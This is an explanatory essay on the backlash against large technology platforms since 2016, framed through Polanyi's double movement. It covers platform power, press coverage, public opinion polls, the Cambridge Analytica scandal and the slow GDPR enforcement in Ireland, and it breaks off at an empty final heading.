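# The backlash against large technology platforms since 2016 as a test of whether societies can protect themselves

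## What it means for a society to protect itself from powerful companies

The techlash is the public, political and legal backlash against the largest technology companies, and commentators usually date its start to between 2016 and 2018. Its main targets are platforms, meaning digital services that connect groups of users, such as searchers and advertisers, and set the terms on which they deal. In the early 2000s Google, Amazon and Apple were far smaller, and Facebook (whose parent company became Meta in 2021) was founded only in 2004. By August 2019 these four and Microsoft were together worth more than $4 trillion, according to the *Stigler Committee on Digital Platforms Final Report* (2019) from the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Legislatures, regulators and courts in the United States and Europe have since written new laws for these companies, sued them and fined them.

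The backlash against large technology platforms bears on the older question of whether society corrects a new kind of company that gains power faster than legislators and courts can adapt the law, and if so, how fast and how far. People now ask this about AI companies too, but platforms have a record long enough to check.

### Polanyi's double movement

The best-known answer comes from the economic historian Karl Polanyi. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he argued that two opposed movements, which he together called the "double movement", shaped the nineteenth century. The first extended markets into every part of life. The trading classes backed it, and free trade was among its main methods. It turned labour, land and money into goods for sale, although people and land are not produced to be sold. The second, which Polanyi called the countermovement, was society's effort to protect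 itself from the damage that expanding markets do. The people whom the market hurt most directly, chiefly workers and landowners, supported this effort through factory laws, tariffs and trade unions.

Polanyi also thought that nobody had planned the countermovement as a whole: "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not." In the 1860s the British Parliament provided for the inspection of gasworks, outlawed coal mines with a single shaft and extended compulsory vaccination. Most of the politicians responsible believed in free markets but were dealing with one practical danger at a time. His best evidence is that governments with little else in common passed much the same laws. England introduced factory inspection in 1833, Prussia in 1853 and Austria in 1883. Free-market writers such as Ludwig von Mises accepted that the countermovement had happened, but thought the market would have resolved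 its own difficulties if impatient and greedy interests had left it alone.

### The countermovement against platforms

Several scholars have applied the idea to technology companies. The fullest political version is *Platform power and regulatory politics* (Cioffi, Kenney and Zysman, 2022). Its "first movement" is the quarter century in which platforms grew with little interference. The companies expanded faster than governments could respond, sometimes ignored existing rules, and spent part of their wealth on political influence. Governments helped by standing back. American law, for example, shielded platforms from liability for much of what their users posted. The companies also had a commercial reason not to wait for permission, because by the time a regulator objected, customers might have no alternative left.

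The "second movement" is the attempt to bring these companies back under public rules, and Cioffi and colleagues place the turning point between 2019 and 2020. Much of the opposition they describe came from other businesses. Walmart and Target opposed Amazon, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* opposed Facebook and Twitter, advertising firms opposed Google's and Facebook's dominance of advertising, and local car dealers opposed online car sellers. Trade unions, minority groups and campaigners joined in with their own aims, many of them unrelated to competition. The two European laws the article relied on most, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, were still proposals when it appeared, so it is evidence that a countermovement had begun but not of where it would lead.

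Cioffi and colleagues caution that this coalition's members often have interests as narrowly economic as those of the platforms they oppose. Microsoft, one of the largest technology companies in the world, supported rules that would make platforms pay for news, and Cioffi and colleagues read this as a way of attacking Google. Detailed rules can also burden small newcomers more than the large companies they are meant to restrain.

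A law can still benefit society when its supporters have narrow motives. Britain's Ten Hours Bill of 1847, which limited the working day of women and young people in textile mills, owed a good deal to landowners. Some were sincere humanitarians, but many others feared that powerful mill-owners would force through cheap food imports and so reduce the rents on farmland. Polanyi argued that society responds to a shared challenge through particular groups, and that a group succeeds when its cause also serves people outside it. So it matters less why a newspaper publisher or a rival search engine lobbied for a law than whether anyone else was better off afterwards.

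Nothing guarantees that a society will respond, or that its response will be benign. Grabher and König (2020), in *Disruption, Embedded. A Polanyian Framing of the Platform Economy*, object to the common view that the double movement is automatic, and point out that movements against the market can also endanger society. Polanyi, writing during the Second World War, traced fascism to a deadlock in which business and labour used their hold on industry and the state against each other.

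### Why platforms become dominant

Suppose two online marketplaces for bicycles open in the same country, one with 6,000 listings and the other with 4,000. Buyers try the larger one first because they are more likely to find what they want there. Sellers then move their listings to where the buyers are, which attracts more buyers. Network effects like this one, where a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, favour the largest provider.

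The larger marketplace then gains other advantages. It records more searches and sales, so it gets better at showing visitors bicycles they will buy. It can afford to pay phone makers to install its app as the default, and most people never change a default. Eventually a bicycle shop has no other way to reach most of its customers, so if the marketplace raises its commission from 5% to 15%, the shop will probably pay.

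Economists say such a market "tips" when it slides towards a single dominant company. The Stigler Center found the same features in the real markets, along with very low costs of serving one more customer. It cited an estimate that Google was paying Apple $12 billion a year to be the default search engine on the iPhone. Microsoft was rewarding people for searching with Bing and still could not take market share from Google.

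This account makes dominance look more inevitable than it is. Facebook overtook an established social network, MySpace. Cioffi and colleagues add that platforms also became dominant by buying other companies, which explanations based on network effects leave out, and that governments could have stopped more of those purchases.

### Four kinds of platform power

Platform power is a platform's ability to set terms for users, rivals, dependent businesses and governments without losing them. It takes four forms, which roughly match the four areas that the Stigler Center's experts studied. A law that reduces one form may not affect the others.

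Power over markets affects large companies as well as the bicycle shop. The Stigler Center noted that Amazon bought advertisements on Google for the search term "Amazon", even though its own site was already the first unpaid result.

A platform also has power over its users' data and attention. Most users pay no money, so instead of charging more, a company with weak competition can collect more data or design its service to be harder to put down. The Stigler Center reported experiments in which mild manipulation of a screen raised the share of people accepting a data protection plan by 228%, with no significant backlash. Aggressive manipulation raised it by 371%, but it annoyed people and they punished the company. A company has less reason to worry about annoying users who have no alternative.

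The third form is power over public speech. By ranking posts and search results, platforms took over much of the work that newspaper editors used to do. In 2019 Facebook was the second-largest provider of news in the United States by share of attention. Three people held voting control of Google and Facebook between them.

Power over governments is the hardest to measure. Part of it comes from ordinary lobbying. In 2018 Google's parent company, Alphabet, was the second-largest spender on direct lobbying among American corporations, Amazon the sixth and Facebook the ninth. But Culpepper and Thelen (2020) argue in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* that some technology companies also have influence because huge numbers of consumers reach goods, services and information on terms these companies set. Policymakers defer to such companies, and the companies can turn their users against a proposed law.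 In Australia, Google used its own services to campaign against a law that would make it pay for news, an example raised in Good Authority's interview with Thelen, *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*. A tobacco company can hire as many lobbyists as Google but has no comparable service through which to address voters.

When governments try to reduce one of these forms of power, they can make another harder to reduce. For instance, forcing a social network to open its systems to competitors would weaken its hold on the market but could also spread personal data among more companies.

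### A test in five stages

A government can respond energetically and change very little, so it helps to divide a response into five stages. The first is harm, as when the marketplace in the bicycle shop example starts selling its own bicycles and lists them above the shop's, and the shop loses sales. The second is public recognition, when people outside the trade accept that there is a problem, perhaps after a newspaper investigation or a parliamentary inquiry. In the third, a legislature passes a law or somebody files a lawsuit. The fourth is a binding decision, when a court or regulator issues an order that the company must obey and that no pending appeal has suspended. The fifth is measurable change, when the shop's sales recover, the commission it pays falls, or its customers begin to buy outside the marketplace.

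A response lag is the time between any two stages, so its length depends heavily on which two one picks. By Polanyi's account, the decisive step in creating England's labour market was the Poor Law reform of 1834, which left workers to choose between wages and hunger. He wrote that protective reactions to that market set in "almost instantly", but the lag is thirteen years if measured from the reform to the passage of the Ten Hours Bill.

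Real cases do not always follow this order. Polanyi reports that the jurist A. V. Dicey looked for a shift in British opinion that would explain the protective laws of the late nineteenth century and found none before the laws themselves. A company may also change its conduct to avoid a ruling, or win on appeal and send the process back a stage. The first stage is often in dispute. Platforms have created enormous benefits for consumers, and they hold most of the data that would show whether they also do harm. The Stigler Center complained that platforms, after refusing access to this data, cited the lack of independent studies as a sign that no harm existed.

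A society protects itself from a platform company by reducing the company's ability to impose its terms on people who cannot leave. The platform need not shrink or disappear, just as cars became less dangerous with traffic lights without being abolished. What counts as evidence of that reduction depends on the kind of power the company has.

| Power over | Successful protection | Partial protection | Failure |
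|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | Rivals gain lasting ground, or dependent businesses get better terms because they can go elsewhere | A harmful practice ends or a fee falls, but businesses still cannot leave | The company pays a penalty and its terms stay the same |
| Users' data and attention | The company collects less, and people can refuse without losing the service | People gain a real choice, but few can use it easily | Consent screens multiply and collection continues |
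| Public speech | Outsiders can check how the service ranks content, and harm from its design falls | Researchers learn more, but the design barely changes | The company publishes reports that nobody can verify |
| Governments | Legislatures pass rules over the company's objections and officials enforce them | Rules pass, but officials delay or soften them | Pressure from the company or its users stops the rules |

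A fine on its own belongs to the fourth stage. If a practice earns €200 million a year for six years and then costs the company a €900 million fine, the company is still €300 million ahead, and it may have won the market in the meantime. Cioffi and colleagues make this point about competition law in general, noting that platforms pay and keep their central place in a market that has already tipped. Investors seem to have reasoned the same way in 2019, when Facebook's share price rose on news of its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency. According to the Stigler Center, an FTC fine against Google over advertising aimed at children was less than Google had earned from the practice.

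A statute is weaker evidence still, because the people it targets can often find a way around it. In the sixteenth century the English Crown tried to stop landowners from turning ploughed fields into sheep pasture and evicting the villagers who had farmed them. Some landowners got their own servants sworn onto the juries. Others escaped the penalty by driving a single furrow across the field so that it counted as ploughed. Parliament kept passing new acts, and later historians took the repetition as proof that none had worked.

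Polanyi disagreed with those historians. The Crown never stopped the enclosures, as these conversions were called, but he believed it slowed them enough for many of the displaced to find another living. He also thought the speed of a change can matter as much as its direction. If he is right, a law that leaves a platform dominant may still have protected people by giving rivals, schools or parents time to adjust. Such a delay counts as partial protection, but it is hard to prove. Proving it requires evidence of how fast the platform would have grown without the law, such as its growth in a similar country that did not pass one. The same comparison can help avoid crediting a court or a legislature when a platform loses ground to a new technology that would have arrived anyway.

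## From tolerance to backlash, 2007 to 2018

American legislators and regulators mostly left the platforms alone for about a decade before the backlash. Their tolerance rested partly on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 provision that broadly protects platforms from liability for users' posts. If a diner falsely writes on a review site that a restaurant has rats, the restaurant can sue the diner but generally not the site, although it could sue a newspaper that printed the same claim as a reader's letter. Section 230 also lets a site remove some posts without becoming responsible for the ones it leaves up. Without this protection, Facebook and YouTube would have struggled to grow as they did, because they could not have checked every post before publishing it. In December 2025 a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill to repeal Section 230 entirely, according to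 Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on Social Media Regulation*.

Competition regulators also let the platforms buy other companies. In December 2007 the FTC cleared Google's purchase of DoubleClick, whose software placed advertisements on other companies' websites. In 2012 it closed its review of Facebook's $1 billion purchase of Instagram, a photo-sharing app with about a dozen employees and no revenue. In 2014 American and European regulators cleared Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, a messaging app, for an announced $19 billion. Regulators concentrated on whether the merging companies already competed. Instagram sold no advertising, and anyone who disliked WhatsApp could install another messaging app within minutes, so both purchases looked harmless. Regulators gave less weight to the chance that a small app would grow into a rival social network. The FTC made that argument when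 it sued Facebook over both purchases in 2020.

The FTC began investigating Google's search engine in 2011. Rival websites accused Google of self-preferencing, or treating its own products better than those of rivals that depend on the platform. In January 2013 all five commissioners voted to close this part of the inquiry. They accepted that Google's changes had hurt some rivals, but concluded that Google had made them mainly to improve its results for users. Google promised to let websites keep their content out of its specialised search services, and to make it easier for advertisers to move their campaigns to other search engines. In 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* published parts of an internal FTC report in which its staff had recommended suing Google over other practices, but not over search ranking. The European Commission took a harsher view of ranking in its Google Shopping case.

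### The early objectors

FTC commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour voted against Google's purchase of DoubleClick because she worried that combining the two companies' data about users would strengthen network effects and entrench Google. The majority replied that competition law gave it no power to block a merger over privacy alone. Yelp, Microsoft and several travel and shopping sites complained about Google's search ranking, but they competed with Google, so their complaints were easy to dismiss as self-interest. An older tradition of criticism had questioned the benefits of computers and other machines decades earlier. *Tech Criticism Before the Techlash*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, discusses two of these critics, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and the historian Lewis Mumford.

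Journalists also reported failures, layoffs and privacy problems throughout these years, but few people noticed. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt explained why in an ITIF interview, *How Pack Journalism and Predictable Crisis PR Responses Have Influenced the Techlash* (2021). In a typical year before 2017, the biggest stories about a technology company were its product launches, acquisitions or stock market debut. Critical stories got so much less coverage that she had to search for them in her data.

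Even a large scandal had limited effect in the United States. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data through Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other companies. Culpepper and Thelen argue that this made European users see the companies as partners in surveillance, which helped strengthen the EU privacy law then being drafted, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). But they also conclude from the episode that angry consumers "have short memories".

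### From Brexit to Cambridge Analytica

Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, and Donald Trump won the American presidency that November. Many journalists and politicians blamed social media for spreading false claims in both campaigns. Later in November, BuzzFeed News reported that in the last three months of the American campaign, the 20 most popular false election stories on Facebook had drawn about 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments, compared with about 7.4 million for the 20 most popular stories from major news organisations. The comparison left out every story below the top 20 in each group, and people can share a story without believing it or changing their vote.

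In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that a Russian organisation, the Internet Research Agency, had bought about $100,000 of advertisements on its service. Facebook later estimated that the organisation's unpaid posts might have appeared in the feeds of 126 million Americans. Many of them would have scrolled past a single post among thousands, so the figure is weak evidence of influence. On 1 November 2017 Facebook, Google and Twitter testified to Congress about Russian interference. In Techdirt's *Donald Trump Caused The Techlash*, Weiss-Blatt writes that hearing the three companies' testimony together made it alarming.

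The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, but the data collection behind it dated from 2014. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, had built a personality quiz app that people logged into with their Facebook accounts. About 270,000 people installed it, many for a small payment. Facebook had designed its systems to share data with apps, so nobody had to break into them. Its rules at the time let an app collect information about a user's friends, including their locations and the pages they had "liked", unless those friends had changed their privacy settings. Kogan's app could therefore gather data on as many as 87 million people, more than 300 for every person who installed it.

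Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign and then for Trump's. When *The Guardian* reported on the arrangement in December 2015, Facebook asked for the data to be deleted but did not notify the people affected. The story became a worldwide scandal only when Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, described the operation to the *Observer* and the *New York Times* in 2018. By then Facebook had stopped apps from collecting friends' data in this way.

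Cambridge Analytica planned to correlate the quiz takers' personality scores with the pages they liked, then use those correlations to predict the personalities of friends who had never taken the quiz. A campaign could then show an anxious voter an advertisement about guns and burglars, and a more traditional voter one about a father teaching his son to hunt.

There is little evidence that this changed many votes. Kogan later said that his predictions were too inaccurate to be much use for targeting individuals, although he had an interest in playing them down. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, examined the company's servers and concluded in 2020 that it had mostly used widely available methods. The regulator also suspected that the company had exaggerated in its marketing how much data it held. Political advertising generally has modest effects.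 In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections, and their best estimate of its average persuasive effect was zero. An effect in a very close race remains possible, but the company's reputation for controlling elections seems undeserved.

The scandal had political consequences anyway. David Carroll reports in *We've had the backlash against Big Tech. Now what?* that negotiators of California's 2018 privacy law could defeat the industry's objections by mentioning Cambridge Analytica. Carroll is a critic of Cambridge Analytica and went to court in England to find out what data it held on him. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to Congress in April 2018. According to The New Atlantis' *The Tech Backlash We Really Need*, the hearings mainly showed that many members were not prepared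 to question him. Zuckerberg replied "Senator, we run ads" when Senator Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook made money without charging its users.

By this time the backlash had a name, "techlash". *The Techlash That Never Happened*, by the investor Erik Torenberg, credits *The Economist* with coining the word. In July 2018, Jonathan Vanian's *Fortune* article *How Data Privacy Blunders and Conspiracy Theories Helped Fuel the ‘Techlash’* still introduced it as a word that "some" people used. By the end of the year, the *Financial Times* had made it a word of the year and Oxford had shortlisted it for its own, as the columnist Leonid Bershidsky recalled in the *Taipei Times* in 2021.

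### How press coverage changed

In October 2016 Weiss-Blatt proposed a study of why technology journalism was too soft on the companies it covered. Coverage over the next year was so critical that she had to change her subject. For her book, *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication* (Weiss-Blatt, 2021), she used a media-monitoring tool from MIT and Harvard to find when coverage of each large company peaked across 253,462 news articles and blog posts. She also analysed 130 press releases, posts and statements in which companies answered criticism, and asked 13 technology journalists and five public relations professionals the same core questions.

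Weiss-Blatt found that 2017 was the pivotal year. Before then, coverage usually peaked around new products, but in 2017 it peaked around scandals. When she asked which story had formed the techlash, all 18 interviewees pointed in one way or another to Trump's election. It lay behind many of the other stories they had written about, though it was not the one they had covered most. Weiss-Blatt thinks the techlash might have been much smaller if Hillary Clinton had won. Nicholas Thompson, then the editor in chief of *Wired*, also dated the techlash to the 2016 elections, according to CJR (2019).

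Weiss-Blatt thinks the election is only part of the explanation. In February 2017 the engineer Susan Fowler published an account of sexual harassment at Uber. Large data breaches came to light at Equifax, Yahoo and Uber, and false stories spread online after a mass shooting in Las Vegas. Journalists also tend to follow one another. A reporter who sees the *New York Times* investigating Facebook will probably look for a similar story, and Weiss-Blatt argues that this habit can turn a few critical articles into a storm of coverage.

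The companies' replies made the backlash worse. Weiss-Blatt found that different companies gave nearly the same answer to very different accusations. They blamed bad actors for misusing a well-meant product, apologised, listed the steps they were taking and added that their work would "never be done". Reporters heard this so often that they stopped believing it.

Her data on coverage are good evidence of when the tone changed but weaker evidence of why. Most of her interviewees were journalists looking back on a change in their own profession, and nobody can observe the coverage that would have followed a Clinton victory. Torenberg shows a chart in which the average tone of *New York Times* articles mentioning Facebook worsens from about 2013, so the election probably sped up a slow decline that had already begun.

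### Whether the public turned too

Torenberg thinks the techlash was "really a fight between media and tech" and that most Americans never joined it. He points out that people like using Uber, Amazon and Facebook, that technology does well in polls comparing industries, and that few voters want presidential candidates to attack it. In his account, the press turned on the platforms when those companies became powerful and seemed to have helped Trump instead of Barack Obama.

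Torenberg also suggests that newspapers may have resented a competitor, though he doubts that this was the main reason. He says that Facebook's revenue overtook newspapers' advertising revenue in 2013, just as the coverage soured, but it did so only in about 2016. In 2013 Facebook earned less than $8 billion, while American newspapers earned more than $20 billion from advertising. Resentment could therefore help to explain the sharp turn after the election, but not the decline that his own chart shows from 2013.

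Other evidence supports his view of the public. Mercatus Center's *Amidst "Techlash," Many Americans Still View Technology Industry in a Positive Light* cites a late 2017 Pew Research Center poll that asked what had most improved life in the United States over the past 50 years. Technology came first with 42%, three times the share for medicine and health. But someone can be grateful for technology and still distrust the companies that sell it, so polls about the companies are more useful here.

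According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact on the U.S.* (2019), the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019, while the share who thought the effect was negative rose from 17% to 33%. The positive share fell by similar amounts among Republicans and Democrats. The Washington Times (2022) reported that in Gallup polls, ratings of the computer and internet industries fell more than those of any other industry between 2017 and 2022, and that much of the decline came before the pandemic.

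Later polls covered regulation and power. The main series come from Anderson's *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (2024), Pew Research Center's *56% of Americans support more regulation of major technology companies* (2021) and Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*, which covers a June 2026 poll.

| Share of Americans who | Readings | Source |
|---|---|---|
| say technology companies have a positive effect on the country | 71% (2015), 50% (2019) | Pew Research Center |
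| want major technology companies regulated more | 51% (2018), 47% (2020), 56% (2021), 44% (2022), 51% (2024) | Anderson; Pew Research Center |
| say social media companies have too much political power | 72% (2020), 78% (2024) | Anderson |
| say social media has a mostly negative effect on the country | 64% (2020), 64% (2024) | Anderson |
| have a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies | 32% (2020), 20% (2026) | Gallup |

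An apparent recovery in Americans' views of technology companies between 2019 and 2024 is probably not real. Pew Research Center's *From Businesses and Banks to Colleges and Churches* (2024) reports that 53% of Americans saw the companies' effect as positive in January 2024, slightly more than in 2019. But the report gives the Republican figure for 2019 as 58%, while the 2019 report gave 44%, so the two reports' figures do not belong to the same series. In the 2019 survey, 18% of people volunteered a mixed view or gave no opinion, while in 2024 only about 3% chose neither "positive" nor "negative".

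The figures on regulation are the hardest for Torenberg to explain, a point David Dagan of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, also makes. About half of Americans wanted stricter rules in most of these years. But Pew first asked the question in 2018, so the series cannot show whether support rose after the election. Support was no higher in 2024 than in 2018, while the share wanting less regulation had grown from 9% to 16%.

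Support was also shallower than it appears from these numbers. In 2021, only 37% of Americans said it would be mostly a good thing for the government to make the largest technology companies smaller. Among people who had heard at least a fair amount about the debate, 69% wanted more regulation, compared with 42% of everyone else. By 2022, support for more regulation among conservative Republicans had dropped from 59% to 35%, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for more regulation of tech companies has declined in U.S*.

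The critics also disagreed about what was wrong. In 2024, 93% of Republicans thought that social media companies probably censored political views they disliked, and 71% thought that technology companies favoured liberals. Only 22% of Democrats saw a liberal bias. A law that made platforms remove more false stories might therefore please some supporters of regulation and anger others. Measures to protect children have wider support. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 78% of adults favour making people verify their age before they use social media, up from 71% in 2023, and that 85% favour requiring minors to get a parent's consent before opening an account.

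Torenberg is right that journalists led the backlash and felt more strongly about it than most people did. But the public also turned against the companies, in both parties and by a wide margin. Most people did not organise, leave the platforms or consider breaking up the companies a priority, so legislators could act without much public opposition but faced little pressure to do so.

### Why users stayed

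Culpepper and Thelen explain this weak pressure by distinguishing between people as consumers, who want cheap rides and fast answers, and as citizens, who care about elections, taxes and privacy. As long as people think as consumers, they oppose rules that might make a service less convenient. Their support for a company weakens when an event sets the company's interests against their own or reminds them that they are citizens.

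Uber lost the political argument in Denmark because Danes had begun to think about it as taxpayers rather than as consumers. In American cities, Uber presented itself as being on consumers' side against inefficient taxi companies, and its app let riders complain to city governments by pressing a button. In Denmark, the largest trade union paid for comic videos suggesting that Uber's drivers avoided the taxes that fund the welfare state. The videos drew more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million.

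The polls of 2018 fit the theory fairly well. Just after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, 56% of American adults in one poll named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least, while 5% named Google. But Facebook still came fifth in a global brand ranking that the polling company YouGov published that July. In another survey early in the year, 56% of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, while 39% wanted the government to do so. Culpepper and Thelen expected consumers' anger to fade, and predicted that any lasting check on the platforms would come from courts and competition authorities, which do not depend on consumers' votes.

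The #DeleteFacebook campaign that began after Cambridge Analytica was not followed by a lasting fall in daily users, although Brian Acton, who had co-founded WhatsApp and sold it to Facebook, joined it. In 2018 daily users stayed at about 185 million in the United States and Canada, and dipped by about 4 million in Europe before recovering. The worldwide number kept growing and reached 1.9 billion by 2021, up 460 million since early 2018, according to Bershidsky. Facebook's revenue rose from $40.7 billion in 2017 to $55.8 billion in 2018. Investors were briefly less confident in July 2018, when the company warned of slower growth and higher spending on safety and privacy, and its market value fell by almost $120 billion in a day.

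Bershidsky concludes that users did not think Facebook evil enough to go to any trouble over it. That is only partly convincing, because network effects make leaving much harder than complaining. A person whose family, school and football club all organise on Facebook will find it harder to keep up with them after deleting it. When Apple began asking iPhone owners whether an app could track them across other companies' apps and websites, they could refuse with one tap, and Carroll reports that fewer than one in ten agreed to be tracked. Other estimates were higher, but large numbers of people clearly did object to tracking once refusing was easy.

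Advertisers had more money at stake than individual users, and they could act together. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies, including Unilever and Coca-Cola, joined a boycott of Facebook that civil rights groups had organised over hate speech. Facebook made some concessions, such as labelling certain rule-breaking posts by politicians. But it had more than 9 million advertisers, and the 100 largest provided only 16% of its revenue. Its revenue from July to September was 22% higher than a year before, and its revenue for all of 2020 was $86 billion. The pandemic was also pushing shops and their advertising online, so the boycott may have done some damage that these figures don't show. Most small businesses could not afford to join the boycott, because they had nowhere comparable to advertise.

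Employees won clearer concessions. In 2018 several thousand people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to design AI for weapons. In November about 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, after the *New York Times* reported that Google had paid $90 million to a departing executive accused of misconduct. A week later Google stopped forcing employees to take individual harassment claims to private arbitration.

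Google probably gave way because skilled engineers were hard to replace and meeting their demands cost little. The protests did not concern its hold on search or advertising, and the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, grew from $111 billion in 2017 to $162 billion in 2019. Google later withdrew its concession on weapons, removing the promise from its published AI principles in February 2025.

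## Privacy law, 2012 to 2026

Culpepper and Thelen expected public authorities, rather than angry users, to restrain the platforms in the end. Privacy regulators got an early chance when the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect on 25 May 2018, ten weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. The European Commission had proposed the law in January 2012, and the European Parliament had given it final approval in April 2016, two months before the Brexit vote. It was therefore not a response to the scandal, though the timing can make it look like one.

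### How the GDPR survived its drafting

The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive that European officials thought was outdated. The Commission's draft was strict from the start. It required companies to get explicit consent to collect people's data and let regulators fine them up to 2% of their worldwide income.

*How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) describes how close companies came to weakening the law. Erika Mann, who had been a member of the European Parliament for 15 years, led Facebook's lobbying team in Brussels. American officials warned that the law would lead to job losses and make crime harder to fight. By May 2013 the committee in charge had received more than 3,000 amendments. Jan Albrecht, who was steering the bill through Parliament, feared it would end up weaker than the law it was meant to replace.

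Edward Snowden's first disclosures about American surveillance appeared that June. Rossi counted articles in leading newspapers in the EU's five largest countries and found that coverage of internet privacy tripled. Companies that had lobbied alongside the American government had to distance themselves from it, and conservative members began asking for a clause against American surveillance. The committee approved a strengthened text that autumn with one vote against, and the full Parliament passed it in March 2014 by 621 votes to 11. National governments took another two years to agree. The final law doubled the maximum fine to 4% of worldwide turnover.

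Rossi cannot show what Parliament would have done without Snowden, but the lobbying had been working until June 2013, and no other event explains such a sudden reversal. But the public's attention did not last. When Parliament voted in 2014, DW's *Vote on privacy package* already described the momentum as fading.

The GDPR cannot count as a result of the techlash. Officials wrote a strict draft when few people were interested, and a scandal about government spying protected it from the companies. The later backlash explains only the pressure to enforce it and some of the laws that other governments passed afterwards. The early start also mattered, because the GDPR took more than six years to go from proposal to application. If the Commission had begun only after Cambridge Analytica and worked at the same pace, the law would have applied from the middle of 2024.

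### What the GDPR requires

Every use of personal data needs one of six lawful bases. An online bicycle marketplace can use a customer's address to deliver a bicycle because it has a contract to do so, and it can keep the invoice because tax law requires it. It can check payments for fraud because it has a "legitimate interest" in doing so, unless the customer's interests outweigh it. Two other bases cover threats to someone's life and the work of public authorities. But the marketplace usually needs the customer's consent, the sixth basis, to track them across other websites and choose advertisements.

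Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if people give it freely, for a specific purpose and through a clear action such as ticking an empty box. They must also be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Consent banners on European websites come from an older rule about cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser, but the GDPR raised the standard they have to meet.

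People can also demand a copy of their data, correct it, move it to another service, and in many circumstances have it deleted. A company must stop using their data for direct marketing if they object. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. For Facebook in 2018, the limit would have been about $2.2 billion.

A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country of its main European office. Most of the American technology giants have theirs in Ireland, so most large cases go to the Irish Data Protection Commission. The commission sends its draft decisions to the other national regulators. If any object and the regulators cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all of them sit, settles the dispute.

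### Enforcement in Ireland

The regulator's largest fines, most of them listed in the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, took between two and seven years.

| Company and fine | Subject | Time from opening to decision | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, €1.2 billion | Sending Facebook users' data to the United States | 2020 to 2023 | Little, because a new EU–US agreement allowed the transfers again before Meta had to stop them |
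| TikTok, €530 million | Letting staff in China view European users' data | 2021 to 2025 | It had already begun moving European data to servers in Europe |
| Meta, €405 million | Exposing children's contact details on Instagram | 2020 to 2022 | It had already made new teenagers' accounts private by default |
| Google, €403 million | Collecting and keeping location data | 2020 to 2026 | It had already changed several practices |
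| Meta, €390 million | Showing personalised advertisements without a valid legal basis | 2018 to 2022 | It eventually asked for consent |

Luxembourg's regulator, which supervises Amazon, fined that company €746 million in 2021.

In several of these cases, the company had changed its conduct before the decision. An investigation may therefore do some good long before it ends, although it is hard to tell whether the company was responding to the regulator, bad publicity or competitors. The Google case covered only May 2018 to February 2020, so the conduct was more than six years old when the Data Protection Commission (2026) gave Google six months to comply.

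The €390 million case tested Meta's business model more than any other. On the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems and his organisation, noyb, filed complaints about Facebook and Instagram. Facebook had just rewritten its terms to make personalised advertising part of its contract with users, and argued that it therefore did not need their consent. The Irish regulator's draft decision accepted this argument, but the European Data Protection Board rejected it. In 2023 Meta switched to claiming a legitimate interest, an argument that the EU's highest court undermined in July. In November, five and a half years after the complaints, Meta began asking European users to accept personalised advertising or pay from €9.99 a month for a service without advertisements. This led to a new dispute over whether people consent "freely" when refusing costs money, which the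 Commission took up under the Digital Markets Act.

Companies have paid almost none of the privacy fines imposed in Ireland. The fines become payable only after a court confirms them, and an appeal stops collection. By April 2026 the Irish Data Protection Commission had imposed €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. Of that, €17 million came from a single Facebook fine, and much of the rest came from hospitals, councils, banks and other organisations that did not appeal. Every fine larger than €17 million was still under appeal.

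The appeals can depend on questions that have little to do with privacy. The Irish regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021, after the European Data Protection Board had insisted on a higher fine than the regulator had proposed in its draft. WhatsApp challenged the board's decision, and Business Recorder reports that a lower court dismissed the case because the board had addressed its decision to the regulator, not to WhatsApp. The parties then spent years arguing about whether WhatsApp could sue. Other cases have not reached the appeal stage. One began with a 2018 complaint by a man who had asked Facebook for a copy of his own data. In May 2026 an Irish court rejected Meta's attempt to stop a draft decision on that complaint, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026).

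Critics often accuse Ireland of protecting companies that bring it jobs and tax revenue. The board's interventions partly support this criticism, because the board pushed for tougher outcomes in the WhatsApp and advertising cases and insisted on a fine in the €1.2 billion case. But RTÉ reported in January 2026 that Ireland had imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, and almost four times as much in total as France, which came second. That is partly because the largest companies are in Ireland, so the totals do not establish how strict its regulator is, though there is clearer evidence that it is slow.

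### What the GDPR changed

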